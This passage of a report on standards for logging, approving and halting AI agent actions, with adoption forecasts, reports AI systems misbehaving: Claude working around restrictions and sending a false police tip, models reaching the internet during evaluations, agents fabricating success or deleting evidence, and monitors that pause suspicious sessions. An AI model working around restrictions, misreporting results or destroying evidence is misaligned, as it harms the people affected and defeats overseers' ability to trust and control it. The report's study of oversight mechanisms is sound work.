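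Kasselman suggested on June 1 that the two camps were partly talking about different time frames. Companies that already use OAuth need fixes they can use within a year, while replacing the underlying systems could take nearly a decade.

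## Logging, approving and stopping agent actions, 2025 to 2026

Suppose agent A pays a forged invoice for €4,800. Dana had allowed it to make payments, and every token was valid. Her firm now needs to know who authorized the payment, whether someone should have checked it first, and how to stop A before it pays another. Permissions alone cannot answer these questions. In 2026 most companies used their own systems to log, approve and stop agent actions. Several groups had begun writing common specifications, but the main ones were still drafts or previews in December.

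### What a log has to show

An ordinary log might hold one line for the payment, with the time, the amount and the words "payment executed". Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that such entries rarely connect an event to what the user wanted, who approved it and which agents passed it along. Mirja Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Their individual IETF draft, dated September 7, proposes four types of record:

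- Interaction records hold what passed between Dana and the agent, including her instructions, approvals and refusals.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, for what, and until when.
- Authorization transition records show each change in an agent's permissions, with the cause and the person or program responsible.
- Action records show what the agent did, as seen at the point where it took effect.

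Adapted from their example, the action record for the payment might read:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-731",
  "trace_id": "invoices-week-49",
  "parent_id": "int-204",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-03T10:00:00Z",
  "actor": "agent-a",
  "on_behalf_of": "dana",
  "action": {
    "target": "payments.firm.example",
    "operation": "pay_invoice"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["dana", "agent-a"],
  "authorization": {
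    "scope": ["payments.create"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-03T10:30:00Z"
  }
}
```

Every record from the same job carries the same "trace_id", and "parent_id" points to the conversation in which Dana gave the instruction. An auditor checks whether A was allowed to pay at 10:00 by replaying the permission changes in order. One record might show that A started at 9:00 with permission only to read invoices, and another that, at 9:58, Dana also allowed it to make payments. If the second record is missing or names someone else, the firm has found a problem it could not have found from the entry "payment executed" alone.

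The firm also needs a reason to believe the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not rely solely on the agent's account of its own actions. In their design, the payment service records the request it received, and a separate auditing service collects the records. Optionally, attestation provides evidence of which software was running when the agent acted, and a transparency log issues a signed receipt for each record, so that nobody can later deny the record existed. The design still depends on services that record honestly, and it works only after the €4,800 has gone. Kühlewind and Birkholz also say that it does not address the alignment of the model behind the agent.

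The case for a shared format is strongest when several companies are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records from all three, the traveler cannot tell whose agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

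Such detailed records add to the privacy problem Flanagan raised about identifying agents. The draft would let a company put only a hash of a conversation (a short digital fingerprint) in the transparency log and keep the text elsewhere. It could also replace the list of agents with an opaque identifier when a request leaves its systems. Even then, the receipt shows that something happened at a certain time.

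### The AUDIT session

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to set up a working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). New groups often begin with a "Birds of a Feather" session, which Wood describes as an early, community-wide discussion (*Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*). Some of these sessions test whether a proposed group has enough agreement and energy behind it, and a narrow enough scope, to be worth creating.

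In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session for about 100 people on *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents. The request listed six areas of existing IETF work that overlapped with the proposal, including OAuth and WIMSE. The IETF declined the request on July 6, according to the request's history, but AUDIT got its session at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November.

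The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May proposed four products: an architecture, formats for audit records, extensions to protocols such as OAuth and HTTP to carry audit information, and advice on running the system. It excluded auditing policies and compliance frameworks. The group would standardize how a firm records Dana's approval, but not which payments need approval or how long the firm must keep the record. That exclusion probably makes agreement easier, since companies in different industries and countries could use the same format without having to follow the same rules.

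The IETF agenda for November allotted AUDIT 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of its scope and charter, and barred presentations of particular solutions. Jonathan Rosenberg, who co-designed the earlier AAuth, was to present use cases for end users, Warren Kumari for companies setting up cloud services, and Nick Steele of OpenAI for auditing audio and text. The chairs planned to close by putting questions to the room. The IETF does not appear to have published the answers by early December, so AUDIT still counts as a proposal.

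Others want to standardize more than the format. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposed five types of audit and a package of evidence for outside regulators to inspect. The May version was an individual draft set to expire on November 24.

### Approving a plan instead of every step

A log can show that someone approved a payment without showing that they thought about it. NIST compares the problem to an attack on multi-factor login, in which attackers send repeated login requests to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent that asks for approval too often has a similar effect, even without an attacker. People learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving, so the approval no longer shows that anyone took responsibility.

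Each click is reasonable on its own, because after a hundred harmless requests, Dana has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and reading it takes time. But the rare dangerous request looks much like the others. More prompts can therefore make the firm's records look better while making its checking worse.

NIST's alternative is an approved "flight plan", which some AI model providers were developing in 2026. Dana might approve this plan on Monday morning:

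- Pay invoices that match an order, from suppliers already on file.
- Pay at most €2,000 per invoice and €20,000 in total.
- Stop at 5 p.m., and ask about anything else.

If the agent handles 300 invoices and 3% of them fall outside the plan, Dana gets nine questions instead of 300, few enough for her to read. One would be about the €4,800 forgery, but a forged invoice for €1,900 that matched a real order would get through.

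The surrounding software or the payment service also has to enforce the plan by checking each payment against its limits. If the plan exists only as text in the model's instructions, a planted message may cause the model to ignore it. OAuth partly supports this enforcement through Rich Authorization Requests, a specification that NIST recommends for permissions more detailed than an ordinary scope. A token could then cover payments up to €2,000 instead of payments in general. NIST acknowledged that standards may not exist for the wider problem of when to involve a person, and no common format for flight plans had emerged.

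In July 2026, OpenAI described another way to ask users for approval less often. A monitor follows an agent's whole session, not just single actions. If the session looks suspicious, the monitor pauses it and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because the test reused known cases, it is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehavior. It also doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms, which would affect whether users keep reading the alerts.

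### Halting an agent

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the most specific public account of a halt system. It describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI runs the system for its own work and has not offered it as a specification for others.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the task. In that time, an agent paying 300 invoices an hour would pay about three more, while one sending ten requests a second would send 350. Stopping the model's output does not reverse what the agent has already done, and it may not cancel requests that other systems have accepted but not yet carried out. A business that runs agents through several suppliers has to halt the model, revoke the agent's access tokens and cancel the work still pending at other services.

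A halt order may not reach every system. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, observes that a record of sending an order does not prove that every system received or applied it. A missing confirmation doesn't prove that the order was lost, either. Suppose Dana's firm orders a stop at 10:00, and every system confirms except the payment service. If the firm assumes that the service stopped, more money may leave. If it assumes that the service is still running and cancels payments by hand, it may interfere with payments that had properly gone through. The firm has to compare the order with what the service actually did.

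In a single-author draft from September, the independent researcher Abak proposes requirements for evidence that an instruction to stop, suspend, revoke, constrain, cancel or override worked. The draft does not specify the stop command itself. Of the functions that permissions do not provide, stopping an agent has the least developed shared specification.

### Two specifications called ACS

The Agent Control Standard, a free, open specification that first appeared in late May 2026, covers the moment before an agent acts. The launch announcement, carried in TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* (2026), presented the standard as the missing counterpart to protocols for communication between agents. In September the standard joined the generative AI security project of OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses.

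OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes hooks, points where an agent platform pauses so that other software can intervene. Before agent A calls the payment tool, the platform would send the details to a "guardian" program, which applies the firm's rules and can allow, change or block the call. If every platform offered the same hooks, the firm could write its rules once and use them for agents from several suppliers. A rule can hold a payment until Dana approves it or refuse all further calls, so the standard is relevant to approval and stopping as well as to logging.

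The standard also covers tracing and an inventory of the components an agent is using. Both are optional, as are tracking where data came from and stronger signatures, according to Pillar Security, a vendor that took part. Optional parts make a specification easier to adopt, but two products that support the standard may share little beyond its core.

In June, Microsoft introduced a separate specification with the same initials, the *Agent Control Specification*. Microsoft complained that firms had scattered their agent controls across prompts, application code, content filters and policy engines. Under the specification, the software running the agent sends the firm's policy and a full description of the situation to a decision program at each intervention point, then enforces the verdict. The specification describes the program as "fail-closed", so an error leads to a refusal rather than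 an unchecked action. The program always returns the same verdict for the same description and policy, so a firm can test its rules in advance, which is much harder when a language model makes the decision.

Both designs separate the decision from its enforcement, as XACML did, and both depend on other companies to build in the hooks, though Microsoft can at least add them to its own products. Both were previews in 2026, and Microsoft warned that details might change before general release. Because both are called ACS, a buyer's request to a supplier for "ACS support" could mean either one.

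### What the incidents changed

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft supplied for customers' websites, to copy data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the thieves copied the data between August 8 and 18 and searched it for more credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20. Google said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

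The Drift agent held bearer tokens, and when one supplier lost them, hundreds of its customers were exposed, even though the agent had not misbehaved. The immediate response was to withdraw the tokens. The longer-term remedies, short-lived tokens and tokens tied to a key, already existed.

Unlike in earlier incidents, the models involved in the 2026 incidents themselves took actions that their developers had not intended. OpenAI began rethinking its safety controls after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. Some of that work could resume only after it met new requirements for network isolation, reduced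 privileges, security logs and simulated attacks. A new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in November that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. It also began requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

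Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during evaluations. Anthropic's fuller report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, said that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

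One of these cases shows the limits of keeping records. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". A complete log would not have shortened the delay unless a person or a monitor had examined it.

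OpenAI and Anthropic made these changes quickly because each controls its own models, network and tests. The companies mostly cut off internet access. A laboratory can do this during training, but a firm cannot if its agent has to pay suppliers. None of the changes gave Dana's employer a log format or a stop command it could use with another company's agent.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirements for logging and human oversight. "High-risk" systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply them and the organizations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its output, override that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act also requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias, the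 tendency to rely too readily on a machine, which is similar to the approval problem NIST describes.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendment resulting from the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from | Covers | Relevant duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 | Hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses | Automatic logs, human oversight, ability to stop |
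| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Products such as medical devices | The same |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | "High-impact" uses such as hiring and lending | Human oversight, documented safety measures |

The AI Act does not define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that the duties depend on what an agent does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that checks and pays invoices generally is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Dana's agent could therefore pay out a great deal of money without being subject to the Act's logging rules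 for high-risk systems, even though a much simpler program that sorts résumés would be subject to them.

The detailed requirements for high-risk agents depend on European standards that were still in preparation. One covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covers logging specifically. In early 2026 the first was a confidential working draft, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the set by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They concluded that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behavior changes over time in ways nobody can trace. This makes records unusually important, because the provider has to show how the system's behavior changed as well as what it did.

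The rules already in force leave gaps. California's law applies to developers, not to ordinary firms that use agents, and its definition of a critical incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a false tip to the police would probably not qualify. South Korea's law covers more organizations, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. OpenAI has responded to the new laws with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its safety policy. The framework describes how the company meets legal requirements, including those of the AI Act, and may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's internal rules.

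Older laws may matter more to Dana's firm. Kühlewind and Birkholz say the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, and the EU's payment services directive require companies to be able to attribute, authorize and audit transactions. Where those laws apply, a company must still be able to do this when an agent makes the payment.

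## How well agents fit the earlier pattern

Using the history of roles and OAuth to predict how agents will be overseen assumes that agents resemble the employees and ordinary programs those controls govern. Agents do resemble them in some ways, but not enough for the whole history to apply.

### What an agent does with its access

Access rules limit which systems an agent can reach, but they do much less to limit what it does there. Agent A needed permission to make payments, and it used that permission to pay a forged invoice. Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission to delete records in bulk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the general point that a valid credential does not settle whether a particular action falls within what the person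 delegated.

Companies have the same problem with people, and they already limit what employees do with their access by using remedies that Clark and Wilson took from bookkeeping. A payment service that accepts only invoices matching an order restricts an agent as well as a clerk. Surapani and colleagues want a check on every tool call and acknowledge that none of the principles behind this is new.

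That reply works for actions that a rule can describe in advance. Judging whether an unforeseen action is sensible usually takes another language model, and its judgments can vary. Operating systems also rely on programs to report their failures accurately, but Steinder and Franke cite studies in which agents under pressure fabricated success or deleted evidence.

Surapani and colleagues also identify a lack of limits on what separately permitted actions add up to. Dana's €20,000 ceiling handles this for one agent on one day, but five agents with separate plans can spend €100,000 between them without breaking any rule.

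### Jobs that change by the hour

Roles save work because a payables clerk does much the same job all year. An agent's tasks can change hourly, and it may discover which services it needs only while working. Steinder and Franke observe that administrators set Kubernetes roles when they deploy a program, and developers register OAuth scopes when they set up an app. Both steps come too early for an agent. Steinder and Franke want permissions that depend on the agent's current goal, its step in the workflow and the data it has already read, but there is no standard way to express such permissions.

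Administrators could not keep up with setting agents' permissions by hand. If an agent starts eight tasks a day, 250 days a year, and an administrator spends five minutes setting permissions for each, that agent takes up about 167 hours of an administrator's time a year. Twenty agents would need nearly two full-time administrators.

A firm can instead give agent A a stable payables role as an outer limit and issue a narrower token for each task. This fits the original design fairly well, since the 1992 rules allowed further checks beyond the role. But some program or person still has to turn each task into a token. A fixed rule covers only the tasks someone foresaw, and planted text can mislead a model that does this.

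The reply fails for a general-purpose assistant. If Dana's assistant reads contracts, books flights and pays suppliers on the same day, it has no stable job, and its role would end up as a copy of her permissions.

### Does oversight pay for itself?

Role-based access control could save money even without an attack, because administrators had far fewer assignments to maintain. But agent oversight mostly adds cost, because monitoring uses computing power and every approval request takes someone's time.

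Oversight could still pay for itself by letting a firm use agents it would otherwise leave switched off. Let v be the value of an agent's work, k the cost of oversight, and l₀ and l₁ the expected losses without and with it. Oversight makes the difference between using the agent and not using it when:

l₁ + k < v < l₀

Suppose an agent saves Dana's firm €20,000 a month, but the firm expects to lose €30,000 a month to errors and fraud without supervision. If oversight costs €5,000 a month and reduces the loss to €4,000, the firm gains €11,000 a month from an agent it would not otherwise run. If the unsupervised loss were only €6,000, the firm would run the agent anyway, and it would lose money by paying €5,000 to prevent €2,000 of losses.

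Oversight is sometimes a condition of deployment, but some organizations deploy without it. Card companies required online merchants to adopt HTTPS, so merchants needed encryption to sell online. OpenAI let some of its paused research resume only under new controls. But the many organizations that ran agents on shared keys did not wait for even basic oversight. Some of those agents may have done low-risk work. The argument that oversight enables deployment is therefore convincing for agents that handle payments or medical records, but much weaker for an agent that summarizes meetings.

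### Why early benefits matter

A control can be worth having and still fail to spread. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain this with a model in which user i pays a fixed cost cᵢ and receives a benefit bᵢ(A) that depends on A, the set of adopters. Adoption can proceed only if users can join in some order in which each one gains immediately. Where Aᵢ is the first i adopters, the condition is:

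bᵢ(Aᵢ) > cᵢ

If nobody gains by going first, nobody adopts, even when everyone would gain by adopting together.

In a simpler version, all users have the same cost c and the same benefit, B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where x is the share of users who have adopted. Q equals e^M − 1, and M is the benefit once everyone has adopted. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the tipping point:

x* = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

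With M = 3 and c = 2, about a third of users must adopt before the next user gains from adopting. If the cost c falls to 1, the threshold drops to 9%. A benefit of 1 that each adopter gets whether or not others adopt has the same effect.

SSH hardly faced this problem. It worked much like the older, less secure remote-login programs it replaced, and organizations used it mainly to reach their own servers, so each got nearly the full benefit immediately. HTTPS spread among merchants and banks but had reached few other sites by 2006, when there were fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million domain names in .com alone.

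Oversight inside Dana's firm resembles SSH because separate identities for agents make the firm's own investigations easier, whatever its suppliers do. Oversight between companies is closer to HTTPS, and Ozment and Schechter identify a difficulty with any scheme for proving identity. While most legitimate agents carry no proof, a shop cannot tell a forged request from a legitimate one that lacks proof. Checking brings little benefit if the shop accepts both, but rejecting both loses customers.

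Ozment and Schechter's own forecast shows that their model is better at explaining what holds back adoption than at predicting whether remedies will work. The forecast was for DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into network addresses. They expected subsidies, mandates for some users and bundled features to bring widespread adoption, though they were unsure how quickly. SC World reported that in August 2008 the US government ordered its agencies to sign their .gov sites. It also quoted Steve Crocker, who chaired a security committee at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, asking why anyone would sign if nobody was checking. Bucknall and colleagues put adoption in single-digit percentages in 2026. Although the IETF took over a decade and several revisions to develop the design, it was not the main obstacle, since *Deploying Cryptography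 in Internet-Scale Systems*, by Yang, Osterweil and colleagues, called its cryptography sound.

### Reasons to expect faster change

Agent protocols have spread much faster than internet protocols did. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after launch, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. A few companies supply most of the leading models and cloud services, so a new default there could reach most users quickly. Google's A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Most new proposals extend OAuth or SPIFFE, which saves years of design work.

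The same concentration lets a few companies reject a change. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits pass the command that starts a local server to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter a user's settings can therefore run other programs. One proposed fix would have let clients start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy, and that application developers must protect them. MCP was 17 months old and already hard to change. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting in the usual way.

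AI may also speed up the technical work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study of this at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

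Suppose AI helps the people who write standards just as much. If a standard takes T months, drafting accounts for a share w of that time, and AI makes drafting s times faster, the new total is:

T′ = T × (1 − w + w/s)

If a standard takes 28 months (T), drafting accounts for 30% of that time (w), and drafting becomes twice as fast (s = 2), the total falls only to about 24 months. Even instant drafting would leave almost 20 months. The role standard would have gained less still, because its text was close to final when it entered committee in 2001, and the next 28 months went to review and voting. AI might have caught the reversed inequality that reviewers missed, but it could not have settled Hal Lockhart's objection to approving the document as a standard at all.

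Faster drafting can even slow a committee down. The OAuth group already had more agent drafts in 2026 than its reviewer could process, and people still had to choose between them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. This suggests that models were still weak at the kind of judgment needed to choose between drafts. After approval, purchasing and audits add delays. Customers can also take years to turn on a control they already have, as many of Amazon's did with its stricter credential service.

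### If task length doubles every 3.6 months

Any slow process has to deal with agents that change while it runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimate that the length of task AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and count the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, the length after t months would be:

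H(t) = 27 hours × 2^(t/3.6)

| Process | Duration | Growth in task length at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's revisions of March and June 2025 | Under 3 months apart | 1.7 times |
| Life of an individual IETF draft | 6 months | 3 times |
| Delay to the EU's rules for listed high-risk uses | 16 months | 22 times |
| The role standard in committee | 28 months | 220 times |
| OAuth, from first discussions to version 2.0 | 71 months | 860,000 times |

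After 28 months, an agent could handle a task that takes a person about three working years. The last row implies tasks of more than 11,000 working years, which is a reason not to extend the trend that far.

The estimate has other limits. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it with more uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Over 28 months, however, a 10% change in either direction would move the result from 220 times to about 130 or 400 times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal multiples of task length do not mean equal gains in ability.

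The gap between tests and ordinary work matters more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If performance on real work improved at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

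Even far slower growth in task length would be a problem for standards writers. If task length doubled only once a year, it would grow fivefold in 28 months. Under a rule that a person must approve each task, each approval would then cover five times as much work. But a field that names the person and the agent would be as useful as before. Specifications for identities and records should therefore last longer than those that assume a certain size of task.

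### Stalled cases and selection bias

Roles and OAuth are well known because they spread, so a history built around them makes success look more likely than it is. XACML and the Orange Book's upper classes only partly correct this. Bucknall and colleagues add several slower cases. The IETF published the specification for HTTPS in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. IPv6, the replacement for the internet's original addressing system, dates from 1998 and serves about half of users today. Reaching the halfway point took roughly 17 years for HTTPS and 28 years for IPv6.

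Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of network standards from ISO and the international telephone authorities, failed despite official support. The European Community, IBM and Digital Equipment all backed it against TCP/IP, the protocols that already ran the internet. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating their work by email sent over TCP/IP.

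The four security upgrades that Bucknall and colleagues discuss are also a selection, chosen to show how hard it is to add security later. All four reached a finished specification. Most drafts that expire leave little trace, and nobody has a full list of proposals, so the record is better evidence of what helps a control spread than of how likely a new one is to spread.

### Lessons from the internet and operating systems

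Bucknall and colleagues conclude that security will become harder to add to agent protocols as more people use them. HTTPS became widespread only after Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and easy to get, browsers began warning about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites. They suggest free scanning of MCP servers, warnings about unverified ones, and similar requirements from large buyers.

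The paper describes the comparison as imperfect. Public money funded decades of early internet research, whereas companies built the agent protocols in months, and the paper does not measure whether MCP already has a security deficit. The comparison is also weaker because the fix for unencrypted websites already existed and only needed to be adopted, while nobody has a robust defense against planted instructions. Models also change every few months, so an agent's weaknesses may shrink or shift in ways that people's susceptibility to scams does not.

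Steinder and Franke place agents in the first of their three phases, experimentation, and note that operating systems and cloud platforms each took about a decade to standardize. They propose 13 building blocks for an agent platform and rate how soon each could be ready. By their rating, identity and authorization could be ready soon, tracing an agent's steps would take longer, and detecting its failures and limiting its behavior need new theory. They advise extending existing systems and specifying only what is new.

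Two earlier eras are weak evidence for a general law, especially since both eventually reached agreement. Agents also fit the single sequence of phases poorly. Tool connections had consolidated around MCP by the end of 2025, while approval and stopping were still experimental a year later. It makes more sense to date the phases separately for each function.

### What carries over and what does not

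These features of the earlier record apply to agents:

- Limits on reach: separate identities and narrow, short-lived permissions reduce the damage from an agent's mistake much as they do from an employee's.
- Reuse: proposals that extend something companies already run have a head start.
- Early benefits: controls that help a single firm on its own should spread before those that need its suppliers and customers to join.
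- Defaults: an optional control can remain unused for years, even after a serious breach.
- Approval: a standards body's vote does not guarantee adoption.

These do not, or only in part:

- Stable jobs: a role suits an invoice agent but describes a general-purpose assistant poorly.
- Labor savings: demand for oversight depends on how much a firm could lose, so it will vary more between uses than demand for roles did.
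- Predictable programs: valid permissions reveal less about what an agent will do than about what an ordinary program will do.
- Time to deliberate: a bank teller's job changed little while a committee spent 28 months on the role standard, but agents will change considerably over a similar period.

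## A dated forecast for agent oversight standards

Seven earlier controls provide a rough basis for estimating when standards for agents will arrive. In the table, "None" means no recognized body has approved a specification, and an empty cell means the date or figure is too uncertain to use. The last three columns count years from the first proposal.

| Control | First proposal | First product | Approved specification | Use by half | To product | To approval | To half |
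|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBAC | October 1992 | After 1994 | February 2004 | About 2010 | Over 2 | 11.3 | About 18 |
| SAML | January 2001 | | November 2002 | | | 1.8 | |
| XACML | 2001 | | February 2003 | | | About 2 | |
| OAuth | October 2007 | By April 2009 | October 2012 | | Under 2 | 5 | |
| Cloud IAM (Amazon) | September 2010 | May 2011 | None | | 0.7 | | |
| SPIFFE | 2016 | Free software by end of 2017 | None | | 1 to 2 | | |
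| MCP | November 2024 | November 2024 | None | | 0 | | |

For SAML and XACML, the count starts when the OASIS committees began work. Vendors had published related designs earlier, so a stricter count starting from those designs would give longer intervals.

The only figure for use by half of users comes from O'Connor and Loomis, who measured role-based access control at organizations with more than 500 employees. Other cases range from about six years, for Amazon's stricter credential service in Datadog's sample, to 28 years for IPv6. This wide range makes widespread use harder to date in a forecast than approval. Approval dates also matter less, since XACML was approved quickly but its adoption then stalled.

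### The calculation

The estimated approval date is:

D = S + f × I

S is the date of the first proposal, I is an interval from the table, and f adjusts for conditions. An f below 1 means approval should come faster than in the past case.

For delegation across several agents, the best starting date is January 2025, when South, Chan and others described linked tokens in enough detail for others to build from. A reasonable alternative is October 2025, when the OpenID Foundation published its paper on agent identity as a call to action. With no adjustment (f = 1), the two starting dates give these results:

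| Starting date and interval | At SAML's pace | At OAuth's pace | At RBAC's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, full interval | November 2026 | January 2030 | May 2036 |
| October 2025, full interval | August 2027 | October 2030 | February 2037 |
| January 2025, half the interval | December 2025 | July 2027 | September 2030 |
| October 2025, half the interval | September 2026 | April 2028 | June 2031 |

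Three of the four dates predicted from SAML's pace have already passed without an approved specification for chains of agents, so SAML is probably too optimistic a model. OAuth is a better model because most agent proposals extend it and many go to the same working group. At OAuth's pace, approval would come between July 2027 and October 2030, depending on the assumptions. RBAC's pace gives a similar answer, 2030 or 2031, if committees now work twice as fast as they did then.

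Changing the starting date moves each result by nine months at most, while halving OAuth's interval moves it by two and a half years. The forecast therefore depends much more on how fast committees work than on which paper came first. The calculation cannot settle whether a standard will be ready by December 2, 2027, when the EU's duties for listed high-risk uses begin. At OAuth's pace, only one of the four results is early enough.

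Each of the other functions needs its own starting date and adjustment factor. The next table uses OAuth's five years for I. The factors are judgments. Authentication gets a low factor because it reuses OAuth and SPIFFE. Records get a slightly higher one because companies need to agree only on a format, not on rules. Stopping gets the highest because it has little existing work to extend and requires other companies' systems to act.

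| Function | Starting date | f | Midpoint | Midpoint with half the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent authentication | January 2025 | 0.7 | July 2028 | October 2026 |
| Delegation across several agents | January 2025 | 1 | January 2030 | July 2027 |
| Action records | May 2026 | 0.8 | May 2030 | May 2028 |
| Stopping | September 2026 | 1.2 | September 2032 | September 2029 |

The table dates records from when Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated their charter, and stopping from when Abak's draft appeared. It leaves out policy decisions because the OpenID Foundation approved AuthZEN in early 2026, so only its use by companies remains uncertain.

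Authentication comes first and stopping comes last with either interval, even if all four functions start in January 2025. With that start date, though, records come a year before delegation instead of four months after it, so the order of those two is close to a guess. Halving the interval gives October 2026 for authentication, but that date has passed without a finished specification, which is some evidence against assuming that everything now moves twice as fast.

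### Five forecasts

In 2002, RTI, the research institute where O'Connor and Loomis worked, forecast the adoption of role-based access control, and in 2010 it checked that forecast. It had to adjust both studies before comparing them because their methods differed. Each forecast here has a fixed test to avoid that problem. A midpoint in the table above corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

| Function | Test | Probability | Deadline | Likely source of the design |
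|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent authentication | The IETF publishes an RFC on how an agent proves an identity separate from its user's | 60% | End of 2028 | Login and cloud companies working through the IETF |
| Delegation across several agents | A recognized body approves a specification that lets a service verify every handover in a chain of three agents | 45% | End of 2029 | The same companies, also through the IETF |
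| Policy decisions | At least two of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accept AuthZEN requests in a generally available product | 35% | End of 2029 | An identity consortium for the request format, and cloud providers for the rules |
| Action records | A recognized body approves a machine-readable format that links a person, the agents involved and an action | 55% | End of 2030 | Network and software companies working through the IETF |
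| Stopping | A recognized body approves a command that halts agents from different suppliers and reports whether each one stopped | 25% | End of 2030 | AI developers and cloud platforms, under government pressure |

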